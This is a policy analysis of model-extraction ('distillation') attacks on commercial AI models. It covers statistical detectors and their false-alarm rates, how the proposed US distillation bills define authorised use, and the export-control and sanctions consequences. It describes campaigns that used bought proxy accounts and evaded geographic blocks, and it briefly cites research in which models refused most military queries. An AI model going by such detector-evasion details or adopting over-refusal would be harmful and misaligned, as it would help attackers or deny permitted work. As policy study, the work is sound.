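Automatic detectors have to find a campaign among all this traffic. A recent design comes from Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. It judges batches of 1,500 prompts instead of single ones. A small language model first turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The detector then measures how far an incoming batch differs from a batch of ordinary traffic, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In words,

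MMD² = average similarity within the incoming batch + average similarity within the ordinary batch − 2 × average similarity between the two batches.

Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 1 and two ordinary prompts have an average similarity of 0.30. If the incoming batch is also ordinary, the score is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60, or zero. The Shenzhen developer's prompts are much more alike, so they might average 0.70 with one another but only 0.25 with ordinary prompts, which gives a score of 0.70 + 0.30 − 0.50, or 0.50. The detector averages this score over 20 ordinary batches and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by comparing ordinary batches with one another, so the detector needs no examples of past attacks.

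Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen pairings of extraction queries with ordinary ones. It flagged every batch made up entirely of extraction queries and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the ordinary batches. When extraction queries made up a tenth of a batch, it caught 93.7% of such batches, but at a twentieth it caught only 59%. Six older methods, adapted to the same test, wrongly flagged between 7.3% and 16.8% of ordinary batches.

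These results are impressive, but the honest batches came from the same collections of text as the reference batches, such as film reviews and reading-comprehension questions, which made false alarms less likely. The 0.3% therefore measures how often a typical honest batch looks unusual by chance, not how often the detector flags an honest customer whose prompts are unusual. It would probably flag the software company in Lyon every time, because the formula uses only prompts and the company's prompts look just like the distiller's.

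The extraction queries came from academic methods that draw on medical questions, encyclopedia text and reading tests. The Chinese campaigns concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, so the detector might do better or worse on their queries.

*Let Them Steal* (2026) presents a different defence, which gives each user a running suspicion score during a session. Its evaluation includes 500 simulated honest sessions of 50 medical questions each. The false alarm rate was 1.3% at one threshold and zero at a stricter one, even for profiles meant to represent heavy honest users. The hardest profile to clear was a student preparing for an exam by asking for one definition after another. For that profile, 95% of the suspicion scores were at or below 0.57, just under the threshold of 0.60. Testing heavy users at all is to the paper's credit, but those users were simulated, and a real evaluation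 firm may behave in ways the simulations don't cover.

### Why most flags could be wrong

A detector with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the customers it flags, because honest customers far outnumber distillers. In a hypothetical example, a model owner has 10 million accounts, and 25,000 of them belong to a distillation campaign, roughly the number that Anthropic reported in the Alibaba case. The detector catches 95% of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

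- Correct flags: 25,000 × 0.95 = 23,750
- False flags: 9,975,000 × 0.01 = 99,750
- Share of flags that are correct: 23,750 ÷ 123,500, or about 19%

About four in five flagged accounts are innocent, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of innocent accounts. Even if it caught all 25,000 distillers, they would make up only 20% of the accounts it flagged. Lowering the false-flag rate to 0.01% would reduce the number of wrongly flagged accounts to about 1,000, and about 96% of flagged accounts would then be distillers.

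The detector of Liu and colleagues falls between these cases. If its error rates for batches also held for accounts, it would flag all 25,000 campaign accounts and about 30,000 innocent ones, so a little less than half of its flags would be correct. Fewer than 3% of flags from the older method with the fewest false alarms would be correct.

It is also hard to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.01%. The 0.3% in the experiment corresponds to about six false alarms in some 2,100 honest batches. By a standard statistical rule, a tester would have to try the detector on about 30,000 independently chosen honest customers without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%. Those customers would need to include evaluation firms and labelling companies in realistic proportions. A model owner might have enough data for such a test, but an outside researcher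 would not.

The calculation applies to screening, in which the owner runs a detector over everyone. The same flag is much stronger evidence if investigators already have reason to suspect a laboratory, perhaps because an employee has talked. If officials start with a flag and then look for a suspect, the 19% figure applies. The inference clause in the 2026 bills permits either approach.

### Judging networks of accounts

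A single account's query records often contain too little evidence to judge intent. The Alibaba campaign described in Anthropic's June letter averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. The activity looks extraordinary only when all 28.8 million exchanges are considered together.

Judging linked accounts together also removes many accidental errors. Suppose investigators find forty accounts that share a bank card, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts at random. If all forty are honest, the chance that it flags five or more is about 1 in 20,000. But if the forty accounts belong to the labelling company, the errors are not random, because all forty are doing the same job on the same template. The detector will probably flag nearly all of them or none, so forty flags are little more evidence than one.

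Combining several signals can mislead when they share a cause. A reseller, for example, produces high volume, shared payment and regular timing because it is a reseller, and an official who treated these as three independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident. Investigators therefore need at least one fact that the innocent explanation does not predict, such as forty invented names or a prompt asking for help with a training run.

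Screening networks instead of single accounts also raises the base rate of distillers. In another invented example, an owner finds 1,000 networks of accounts with signs of false identity, and 20 of them serve distillers. A detector that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 19 distilling networks and about 10 others. Roughly two-thirds of its flags would be right, and investigators could examine 29 networks by hand, but not 123,500 accounts.

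Anthropic already tries to attribute proxy activity to an organisation and act against all the accounts involved, rather than banning them one at a time. This can attribute too much to one organisation. One network in the February disclosure ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and carried unrelated customers' requests alongside the distillation. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who assigned everything in such a network to one laboratory would overstate that laboratory's campaign and might blame it for a competitor's. The model's owner can justifiably ban the whole network, since the accounts are fraudulent whoever uses them, but it needs evidence about particular queries before it names a laboratory.

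The owner can respond more mildly to weaker evidence. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, its systems can require the customer to verify its identity, and they ban accounts that fail. If only 19% of flags are right, about four honest customers go through an identity check for every distiller flagged, which is a tolerable nuisance. The labelling company can pass the check in an afternoon. The owner then knows who the company is, but still has to find out what the company does with the labels and whether its contract allows that.

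## Separating authorised API use from illicit distillation

Under both distillation bills, training is not an attack if the owner of the queried model has permitted it, so the labelling company's contract would help determine whether it had carried out an attack. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives excludes training that complies with the terms governing access to the model, or that takes place "within a permitted exception or the express authorization of the owner". The U.S. Senate text uses almost the same words.

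### What the exclusion adds

The definition of an attack already covers only "unauthorized" extraction, so the exclusion changes nothing for most customers. If the contract lets the labelling company train on the model's answers, the extraction is authorised and officials don't need to consider the exclusion. The bills also call authorised training legitimate in their opening findings, and mention it again when they describe which foreign parties are entities of concern. The repetition suggests the drafters mainly wanted to reassure customers.

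The exclusion measures permission against the contract, which prevents an official from arguing that the owner authorised the company to query the model but not to extract its capabilities. It also lets a private agreement override the published terms. If an owner gives a university written permission to train on 100,000 answers, the exclusion protects the university even though the standard terms forbid such training.

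The word "express" is less helpful to customers. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, an essay by Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, reports that owners have largely not enforced their bans on training competing models. Suppose a start-up in Toronto has trained on a model's answers for a year, and the owner knew and never objected. The start-up has tacit permission at best. It could argue that its extraction was not "unauthorized", but an official would answer that Congress wrote "express" to exclude tacit permission.

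The compliance test is also strict, because the training must comply with all the "terms, conditions, and restrictions" on access, including those unrelated to training. If the labelling company has permission to train on the answers but breaches the terms by letting two employees share a login, it no longer qualifies on this ground. It is probably still not an attacker, because the owner authorised the training, but a shared login is arguably an unauthorised credential.

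Neither bill defines "permitted exception" or uses the phrase anywhere else. The drafters may have taken it from OpenAI, whose standard business contract bans certain training "except for a Permitted Exception" and defines the term. If so, the phrase means an exception in the owner's contract and adds nothing, because training within such an exception already complies with the terms.

Courts try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, so a customer's lawyer would look for another meaning. The phrase could refer to an exception that the law imposes on a contract. European Union law, for example, lets the lawful user of a program study how it works, and a contract cannot remove that right. A laboratory in Berlin might call this a permitted exception. The argument is weak, since training a rival model goes well beyond studying a program, but Congress could remove the doubt by writing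 "an exception in the owner's terms".

### The effect of the owner's consent

In ordinary export law, the seller's consent cannot make a forbidden sale lawful. A chip maker willing to supply Zhipu still needs a licence. Under the distillation bills, the model owner's consent removes the offence. If an American company signed a contract letting Zhipu train on 20 million of its model's answers, the bills would not treat this as an attack. They would if Zhipu collected the same answers through false accounts, although China would gain the same ability either way.

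The offence therefore resembles trespass more than smuggling, which fits badly with findings that present extraction as a threat to national security. Supporters can reply that American owners have strong commercial reasons not to train their competitors, and that the government has other powers over sales it opposes, as Anthropic discovered in June. This reply is sound for today's leading companies, but a company that was short of money, or whose model was about to become obsolete, might gladly sell a licence to distil it.

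The owner can also use its consent as leverage in a commercial dispute, because the threat of a federal finding would raise the price it could demand. If officials were investigating the Berlin laboratory, the laboratory could offer to buy a licence from the owner. Neither bill makes clear whether permission granted afterwards would count. The words "conducted within" suggest that the permission must exist when the training takes place, but an owner who had just been paid might stop helping the investigators.

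### What the owners' terms allow

The three largest American sellers of closed models all restrict training on outputs, with differences that would matter under the bills.

| Point | OpenAI | Anthropic, as recorded by ConductAtlas | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers may not | use outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | access the service to build a competing product, including to train competing models | use the Gemini API to develop models that compete with it |
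| Exceptions in the clause | classifiers and similar models that the customer does not distribute; customising OpenAI's own models through its services | whatever Anthropic expressly approves | none |
| Location | listed countries only | supported countries only | listed regions only |

ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, captured Anthropic's clause in May 2026. OpenAI's clause comes from its May 2025 contract and also appears in the version that the US government approved on 30 April 2026 for its own purchases.

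The three owners forbid their business customers to train models that compete with the owners' own, but not to train models in general. An official who wanted to rely on a breach of terms would therefore have to decide whether a customer's model competes with the owner's. This becomes harder as the owners expand. Each time OpenAI enters a new market, its ban covers more models, even though the wording of the clause stays the same. Its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, cover products for health care, personal finance and website building, and agents that make purchases. A model that answers questions about household budgets might not have competed with OpenAI in 2023, but it probably does now.

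The clauses also prohibit different acts. Suppose a company collects 20,000 explanations of faulty code to repair its own software, and a year later decides to train a competing model on them. This breaches OpenAI's clause, because the company has used outputs to develop a competitor. The company could argue that it did not breach Anthropic's clause, because it never accessed the service in order to train a model. The same conduct might therefore be an attack on one company's model but not on another's.

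Individuals may have less freedom than businesses. Anthropic's separate consumer terms for the Claude.ai website extend the ban to training AI models more generally. A hobbyist who pastes answers from the website into a training file could break a term that would not bind a business using an API key.

Providers restrict access by restricted-party status and ownership as well as by the user's location. OpenAI forbids customers to use its services for the benefit of anyone on US restricted-party lists, including the Entity List. BIS's rules may allow an American company to answer Zhipu's queries despite Zhipu's listing, but OpenAI's contract bars Zhipu because of it. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to companies that are more than half owned from countries it does not serve, wherever they are based, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore cannot lawfully open an account.

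Owners sell permission to distil, mostly for use within their own product lines. OpenAI's distillation tools, launched in October 2024, let customers save the answers of a large OpenAI model and use them to train a smaller one. Customers never received the smaller model's weights and paid OpenAI for each use. Amazon's cloud service later offered the same arrangement for Anthropic's models, with a larger Claude model as the teacher and a smaller one as the student. Google lets cloud customers tune Gemini models on their own examples. The exclusion therefore most clearly protects customers who train a model that the owner, or its cloud partner, continues to control.

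The labelling company's position in the insurance example is less certain. If the insurer itself had queried OpenAI's model and trained a classifier for its own complaints department, the exception for undistributed classifiers would clearly apply. But the labelling company would be training the classifier for a client, and handing it over is a form of distribution. The company would then have to show that a program for sorting insurance complaints does not compete with anything OpenAI sells.

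### Six customers

Six customers all use OpenAI's models on the terms described above. Comparing them shows how much the result depends on the contract and how much on the rest of the definition.

A start-up in Ohio saves 50,000 answers from a large OpenAI model and uses OpenAI's own service to train a smaller one on them. OpenAI permits this, so the exclusion applies. The start-up would also be safe without the exclusion, because officials could not identify an American company as an attacker even if it broke its contract. The exclusion matters more for a start-up in Toronto doing the same thing, because that company is not American.

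Suppose a laboratory in Berlin opens an account in its own name, pays its bills, and trains a rival chatbot on two million of the API's answers. It has deceived nobody, but it has breached a contract term by extracting capabilities to train another model. The extraction therefore counts as an attack, which makes the laboratory an entity of concern.

Deciding whether the laboratory broke its contract may be difficult. OpenAI's contract with European customers is governed by Irish law and requires most disputes to go to a private arbitrator. An American official would have to interpret the contract under Irish law before finding a breach, and the arbitrator might later reach the opposite conclusion. Neither bill specifies what would happen then.

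A laboratory in Shanghai that buys thousands of accounts from a proxy network and sends 20 million queries through them to train its next model cannot claim the exclusion, because it has evaded the geographic restriction, used false credentials and broken the ban on training competing models. Both bills target this case, and the only difficulty is finding out who was behind the accounts.

A student in Chengdu uses a virtual private network (VPN), which makes her connection appear to come from another country, to get a model's help with her history homework. She is in a country of concern, has no permission to use the model and has circumvented a geographic restriction, so the exclusion for authorised use does not cover her. She is still not an attacker, because she is not using the answers to build or improve another model.

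A student in a machine learning course might have to train a small program to tell polite messages from rude ones. If she asked an AI model for 300 sample messages and trained the program on them, she would meet every part of the definition. No sensible official would pursue her, but the bills rely on officials' judgment to protect her.

A university in Melbourne might send 100,000 prompts to a model to study how often it gives dangerous medical advice. If the researchers only count the dangerous answers, they are not training a model, so this is not a distillation attack, although a detector might well flag their account.

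The position changes if the researchers use the answers to train a classifier that recognises dangerous advice. OpenAI permits this as long as they don't distribute the classifier. Scientists normally publish their tools so that others can check the results, but publication would take the university outside the exception. OpenAI could argue that the published classifier competes with its own moderation tool. The researchers might also have used jailbreaks to test the model, but OpenAI's contract forbids customers to bypass its safety measures. Whether a safety filter counts as an "access control" under the bills is debatable.

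The university could avoid all these problems by getting OpenAI's written permission. But OpenAI could refuse, for example because the study might embarrass it. A company that can decide which research on its model is authorised has some power over what outsiders find out about that model.

A company in Seoul buys access through a cloud reseller, whose order form states that customers may train on the outputs. It trains a customer-service model on 300,000 answers and sells the result. OpenAI's standard agreement probably forbids this, but under that agreement an order form, including a reseller's, prevails if the two conflict. The company therefore has a good argument that it complied with its contract. OpenAI might reply that the reseller had no authority to make such a promise, but the company could hardly have known that.

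Neither bill protects a customer who relied on a reseller in good faith. The authorisation must come from the owner, and the exclusion refers to the terms "governing access" without specifying whose terms prevail. The House bill also counts a reseller's ban, so the customer has to obey whichever contract is stricter, the owner's or the reseller's.

The company in Seoul might also argue that the reseller is an "owner". Both bills define an owner as an American party with sufficient rights to authorise or restrict others' access, and those rights can be purely contractual, so a large cloud company might qualify. That would protect the company in Seoul, but it would also make a cloud company's stricter terms count under the BLADE Act, a result the Senate drafters seem to have wanted to avoid.

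### Federal penalties for breaking a private contract

The results in Berlin and Seoul illustrate the main objection to the bills. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill but thinks it relies too heavily on terms of service. She argues that federal sanctions should not depend on these private contracts, which vary between companies, change often, and prohibit much that poses little security risk.

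The simplest defence of letting a model's owner decide which uses are authorised is that someone has to grant permission. A guest becomes a trespasser when the householder asks him to leave, and Congress does not have to list the acceptable reasons for asking. The bills also punish only breaches of terms that specifically ban training another model. But the rules of trespass are familiar and much the same for every house, while the terms for AI models are long, differ between companies, and depend on what the owner is selling at the time.

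The complaint that terms change often is only partly right about OpenAI's ban on using outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) already included the ban and allowed some exceptions. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* dates the current agreement 1 January 2026 and had recorded no change to it by 21 October. OpenAI's terms for particular services change more often. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms* records additions in June and September 2026, and OpenAI updated those terms again in November.

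OpenAI can nevertheless change the ban when it chooses. For most customers, it must give 30 days' notice of a change that materially affects their rights, and a customer who keeps using the service accepts the new terms. Suppose the company in Seoul collects its answers in March, OpenAI tightens the ban in May, and the company trains its model in June. The exclusion covers "training activities conducted in compliance" with the terms, so the terms in force in June would probably apply even to answers the company obtained properly in March. A customer with a signed order form has more protection, because the contract generally exempts existing order forms from later updates.

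Differences between customers' contracts support Maldonado more strongly. Under the government's version of the contract, a material change takes effect only if both sides sign it. That version also lets OpenAI suspend service only when the law requires it or in a security emergency, whereas OpenAI may suspend an ordinary customer for any breach.

Maldonado also wants the government to explain how its own training practices fit the standard it would impose on others. The Defense Department's 2026 AI strategy calls for models free from usage restrictions that might limit lawful military work. She cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of operational military queries, which gives the department a reason to train models that will answer. She accepts that training on lawfully licensed models is quite different from fraud. The bills could not apply to an American agency, but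 the department's contract with OpenAI contains the same ban on training competitors that would make the Berlin laboratory an attacker.

Lambert's objection concerns the effect on research. He thinks that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have probably distilled a closed model to some extent. Only one prominent company had lost access for doing so before the recent Chinese cases. Model owners have tolerated a widespread practice that their contracts forbid, and a federal law would increase the legal risk for everyone who had relied on that tolerance. Lambert predicts in Interconnects that Western academics and small companies would suffer more than Chinese laboratories, which would probably continue distilling anyway.

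The bills as written threaten American researchers less than Lambert fears, because they let officials identify only foreign parties and their definition covers only closed models. Nvidia's Nemotron models, which he describes as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, would be unaffected. His objection is much stronger for researchers in Canada or Germany. It also applies indirectly to Americans who build on a Chinese developer's open-weight models if the government later penalises that developer.

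Lambert also points out that it can be hard to say which model a new model was distilled from. A team might use a closed model to create training examples for a small program that converts PDF files into clean text. It might then run the program on millions of documents and train a large model from scratch on the result. It is unclear whether the large model is distilled from the closed one. The bills avoid part of this problem because they define an attack by the act of extraction. If the first team publishes the text and a second team trains a model on it, the second team has extracted nothing from the closed model and is not an attacker. The first team might be one, even if its large model retained hardly any of the closed model's ability.

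Benchmarking, in which researchers compare models on standard tests, should be safer. Maldonado warned in her earlier article that a badly drafted law might criminalise it. The definition in the bills requires a purpose of building or improving another model, so a research group that only publishes scores falls outside it. A developer that uses the scores to decide how to improve its own model comes closer to meeting it.

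### Authorisation in computer-crime law

Courts have already had to decide whether using a valid login for a forbidden purpose counts as acting without authorisation under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking.

In *Van Buren v. United States*, a police sergeant in Georgia had taken about $5,000 to look up a number plate in a police database, which department policy allowed him to search only for police work. The Supreme Court held in 2021, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for using it did not affect that. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down. It worried that the government's reading of the law would criminalise employees who read the news on a work computer against office policy.

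The Court left open whether a contract alone can bar access, without a technical barrier. Sokhansanj relies on the decision to argue that breaching an AI company's terms is rarely a computer crime. But he thinks evading an account block could be one, and cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a public state website to extract protected records.

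In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, hiQ used automated programs to collect public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff might leave. LinkedIn ordered it to stop. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held in 2022 that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably did not apply to profiles that anyone could view without a password. Later that year, a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case offers little protection to distillers who use an API, because an API requires an account. But it shows that courts can treat breach of contract and unauthorised access as separate questions.

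By these standards, the Shanghai laboratory's false accounts look like the borrowed credentials in Cuomo. The Berlin laboratory is in the police sergeant's position, because it used a valid login for a purpose the rules forbade. The distillation bills would treat both laboratories as attackers. Congress may do this, because the Supreme Court was interpreting one statute and did not limit what another could prohibit. The bills also lead to lists and sanctions, whereas the sergeant faced prison. But the Court's practical worry still applies, because a law that requires only a forbidden purpose reaches everyone who uses an ordinary account in a way its provider dislikes.

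### Other ways to draw the line

Congress could change the definition in at least four ways.

The definition of illicit distillation could require intentional account fraud as part of a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities, as Maldonado proposes. A breach of terms alone would no longer be enough.

A legislature could set fixed statutory terms, for example by forbidding foreign parties from training a general-purpose model on a closed model's answers without the owner's written permission. Everyone could then read the same rule, and the owner's contract would matter only where it granted permission.

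One option is to keep the present definition and add a *research safe harbour*, which would exempt non-commercial researchers who use their real names. Maldonado proposes statutory safe harbours for academic research, security testing and open-source development.

Finally, it could keep the definition and add a *scale threshold*, such as one million exchanges by one operator within 90 days.

The table applies each draft to the six customers. It assumes that the student and the university each train a model, since otherwise neither is an attacker under any draft. "Yes" means the customer has carried out an attack.

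| Customer | Bills as written | Fraud and systematic extraction | Fixed statutory terms | Research safe harbour | Scale threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio start-up, owner's own service | No | No | No | No | No |
| Berlin laboratory, real name, 2 million answers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shanghai laboratory, bought accounts, 20 million answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chengdu student, small program, 300 answers | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
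| Melbourne university, published classifier, 100,000 answers | Possibly | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul company, reseller's permission, 300,000 answers | Possibly | No | No | Possibly | No |

A scale threshold is the easiest change to draft, but the known campaigns differ too much in size for it to work well. A threshold of one million would have excluded the campaigns that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February and to Xiaomi in September. A threshold of 100,000 would include both, but it would also include the Melbourne study. Distillers could also spread their work across operators to stay below the threshold.

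The research safe harbour would attract impostors, since distillers have already abused Anthropic's arrangements for researchers. The real-name condition would help, but would exclude the student in Chengdu. An exemption for open-source development would be riskier still. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their models, and without further conditions they could claim the exemption for the campaigns that prompted the bills.

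Fixed statutory terms would answer the complaint about private contracts, and they give sensible results in all six cases if Congress wants to penalise the Berlin laboratory. But they would require a definition of "general-purpose model", and developers would immediately test its limits. A distiller could train ten specialised models, for coding, mathematics and so on, and combine them later. Congress, which is slow to update definitions, would also have to revise this one as the technology changed.

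Requiring fraud produces the fewest doubtful results. It also requires proof of false identities, which is easier to establish than purpose. Sokhansanj also recommends concentrating on fraudulent access and evasion, and Lambert wants people to call the Chinese laboratories' conduct jailbreaking or abuse instead of distillation.

A fraud requirement would let the Berlin laboratory escape, but it would exclude few of the developers that worry Congress. The leading American owners do not serve China, so a Chinese laboratory generally has to deceive somebody to get an account. The requirement would mainly benefit companies in allied countries that used their own names. An owner can close such a company's account and enforce the contract against it in the ordinary way, but these remedies are little use against a laboratory in Shanghai.

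If the Berlin laboratory collected the answers under its own name and quietly sold them to the laboratory in Shanghai, a narrow definition of account fraud would miss it, because its name and payment details would be genuine. The statute could cover this by defining fraud to include hiding from the owner that one is collecting answers for someone the owner bars. OpenAI's contract already requires customers to promise that they and their users are not on restricted-party lists. A similar promise about who will receive the answers would give investigators a specific false statement to prove.

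## From a finding to a penalty: lists, export bans and sanctions

Under either distillation bill, officials would make a finding against the developer behind a model extraction attack, publish its name, and restrict what others may sell it and what anyone may do with its property in American possession. Neither bill makes the attack a crime or lets the government fine the developer. The bills reserve fines and prison for people who break the property restrictions, most of whom would be American.

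### From enactment to a public list

If the president signed either bill on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have 180 days, until 30 June, to determine which foreign parties had carried out attacks and which had supplied accounts. It would work with the agencies on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, which settles disagreements between departments over export licences.

Besides naming attackers in the assessment, officials must estimate how many attacks foreign parties attempted over two years, describe the attackers' methods, identify any government agency in Russia or China that helped, and assess the economic and security damage. They must also examine the strengths and weaknesses of different detection methods. This is sensible, but officials will already be relying on those methods to name attackers in the same document.

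Commerce would send Congress an unclassified report by 30 July, perhaps with a classified annex, and update it every year for three years. According to Just Security, this process is valuable because the government normally builds sanctions cases in secret, and a report would give Congress something to check. The article also anticipates findings on how much each laboratory depends on distillation, so that the government can fit its response to the case. The bills do not require such findings. They require the report to cover the consequences of successful attacks, which officials could do with one estimate for all the attackers together.

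Commerce would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of foreign parties that had conducted or directed attacks "in the past year". If the developer in Shenzhen ran its forty accounts in November 2026, a finding in June 2027 would put it on the list. Xiaomi's campaign of March and April 2026 and everything Anthropic disclosed in February would be too old by then, so the companies involved would be listed only if they had distilled again. Neither bill specifies the date from which officials count the year. Proxy account networks would be listed only if they also conducted or directed an attack, although their names would be useful to a model owner checking new customers.

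### "May" and "shall"

The bills differ most in what follows a finding. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the End-User Review Committee, a group of officials from several departments that manages the Entity List, would vote by 30 July on whether to add the attackers. The president "may" then freeze their property under IEEPA. The U.S. Senate text uses "shall" for both steps, so officials would have to list every attacking entity they had identified, and the president would have to block its property. The Senate clause on listing is still headed "Consideration of addition to Entity List", presumably left over from the House version, even though listing would be mandatory.

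| Point | House bill | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Committee decides by majority vote | BIS must add the attacker |
| Findings that lead to listing | Later assessments only, read literally | First and later assessments |
| Related companies | Affiliates, by ownership of 50% or more | Subsidiaries, by ownership of 50% or more |
| Freezing of property | President may order it | President must order it |
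| Waiver | None | President may waive either penalty for a named party |
| Public attackers list | Up to five years | No end date |

The Just Security article prefers "may" because a mandatory trigger would prevent a president from postponing sanctions, making them depend on the laboratory's behaviour, or using them in talks with Beijing. A laboratory might, for example, close its false accounts and give commitments that the government could verify in return for avoiding sanctions. Verification would be hard, because the laboratory could close the accounts that investigators knew about and continue through a proxy network, and the models' owners would have to detect the distillation again.

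A threat also gives little leverage if nobody expects the government to act on it. Just Security concedes that American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property have a disappointing history. The BLADE Act makes sanctions the default, which the president can waive only by certifying to Congress in writing that the waiver is in the national interest and explaining why. This legal test is easy to meet, but the president has to meet it openly and separately for each party. The waiver preserves most of the bargaining power that Just Security argues for protecting.

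The mandate has a different weakness. If every finding leads to sanctions, officials who don't want sanctions have a reason not to make the finding. They could decide that the evidence against a politically sensitive company is insufficient, and Congress would then learn less than under the House bill.

Mandatory penalties also make the broad definition more dangerous. The laboratory in Berlin that trained a rival chatbot under its own name would have its American assets frozen over a breach of contract unless the president signed a waiver. The Senate's listing clause covers entities, not individuals, so it does not apply to the student in Chengdu who trained a small program on 300 answers, but the blocking clause does. Officials would surely leave her out of the assessment, but under the House bill they could name her without penalising her.

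### Who escapes the House vote

The House clause on the Entity List directs the committee to vote on entities that officials have identified "pursuant to subsection (e)". Subsection (e) provides for routine assessments to find attacks that occur after Commerce has completed the first assessment.

With the dates used above, Commerce completes the first assessment on 30 June and the committee must vote by 30 July. Read literally, the clause requires a vote only on entities that attacked during those thirty days. The developer in Shenzhen, whose campaign took place the previous November, appears in the first assessment but never comes up for a vote unless it attacks again. The clause sets no later deadline for another vote.

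The sanctions clause has no such limit, because it refers to both assessments. The president could freeze the developer's property for a campaign that the committee did not have to consider for the Entity List, even though listing is usually the milder penalty. This difference between the clauses is almost certainly a drafting mistake. IAPS and Just Security both describe the vote as if it covered everyone officials identify. The version Huizenga offered in the U.S. House in June still repeats the wording.

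A court might be reluctant to correct a clause that cites one subsection so precisely. The practical damage would be limited, though, because the mistake affects only whom the committee must consider. The committee can already list any foreign party under its ordinary "reasonable cause" standard.

IAPS recommends, as a minor correction, that the listing clause borrow the "entities of concern" language of the sanctions clause. Copying the whole phrase would bring in the first assessment and close this gap, but the listing clause would no longer reach the independent reseller in Singapore, which is not an entity of concern. The House listing clause can currently reach that reseller because it covers any entity that officials identify as having facilitated attacks through a network of accounts.

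The BLADE Act already has this second gap. Its listing and blocking clauses both apply to a supplier of accounts only if it is a "person of concern". The reseller in Singapore therefore escapes both mandatory penalties, even if a later assessment names it. Congress could fix both bills by amending them to refer to the two assessments and to name account suppliers.

### Withholding goods to punish queries

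Listing the developer in Shenzhen would barely change its access to advanced American chips, which it already could not buy freely. But a listing could extend licence requirements to ordinary equipment and software that otherwise need no licence, and many suppliers would stop dealing with the developer altogether to be safe.

The listing would withhold chips and files from the developer, but it would not stop the developer from querying an American model and collecting its answers, which was the original offence. BIS's advisory opinions treat the use of software on a remote server as a service, not an export, so an American company that answered the listed developer's prompts would not be sending it an item. OpenAI's contract bars restricted parties, but it also bars users in China, and the developer had already got round that ban by using forty false names.

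A penalty can work despite such a mismatch. American states suspend the driving licences of parents who fail to pay child support, although the debt has nothing to do with driving. The penalty works if the parent wants to drive. Likewise, an Entity List placement works if the developer still needs American goods and cannot get them by other means.

If export controls keep chips from the distiller, they also make the collected answers less useful, because the distiller needs chips to train a model on them. IAPS cites reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which exporters may not send there without a licence. If those reports are right, a listing would have added another prohibition on a supply that was already unlawful.

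If Congress also passed the House version of the Remote Access Security Act, BIS could apply the listing to API access. It could write a rule requiring a licence before anyone gave a listed party remote use of a closed model. Without this power, the distillation bills have to rely on sanctions to restrict that use.

### Whether blocking would close the API

Blocking under IEEPA would do much more. American banks would freeze any money they held for the developer, American cloud companies would have to stop serving it, and it would lose access to most payments in dollars. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers most American sanctions, normally treats providing a service to a blocked party as a forbidden transaction. Answering the developer's prompts would count as a service even though no item was transferred.

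The model's owner would still have to recognise the developer. Civil liability under IEEPA does not depend on fault, so an owner that served forty accounts opened under false names could break the law without knowing it. OFAC considers a company's precautions when it sets a penalty and would probably treat a deceived owner leniently. Even so, the owner would have reason to demand more identification from all its customers, including honest ones whose traffic resembles a distiller's.

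Congress often waives IEEPA's formal requirement of a declared national emergency when it writes a new sanctions law. Neither distillation bill does so, which could cause trouble. The president could declare an emergency over distillation or try to use an existing one, but the Senate drafters want blocking to be automatic, so they would do better to waive the requirement.

IEEPA also contains an exemption that might protect a model's answers. The president may not use the statute to restrict, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress wrote the exemption with books, films and records in mind but extended it to every format. Both bills rely on IEEPA and neither mentions the exemption, so it presumably applies.

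OFAC reads the exemption narrowly, to cover only material that already exists in full when the parties make their deal. A publisher may sell a finished novel to a reader in a sanctioned country, but may not write one to order for a sanctioned customer. A model's answer does not exist until the customer sends the prompt, so on OFAC's reading 20,000 explanations of faulty code would be work done to order.

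The developer's lawyers would reply that the statute itself contains no such limit. They would also cite the TikTok cases of 2020, in which two federal judges suspended restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app partly because they would have indirectly regulated the videos and messages that users exchanged. The comparison is imperfect because TikTok's users were sharing material they had made themselves, whereas a distiller buys the output of a company's service. The government has the better argument about bulk API use, but a blocked laboratory could still invoke the exemption in court.

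The exemption is stronger for traffic in the opposite direction. If Moonshot were blocked and an American start-up downloaded the published weights of one of its models, a court might well call the download an import of informational materials, because the file would already exist in full and anyone could obtain it. Americans could therefore keep using a model trained on answers Moonshot had bought, even if blocking stopped it from buying more. Paying Moonshot for support or a commercial licence would be much riskier.

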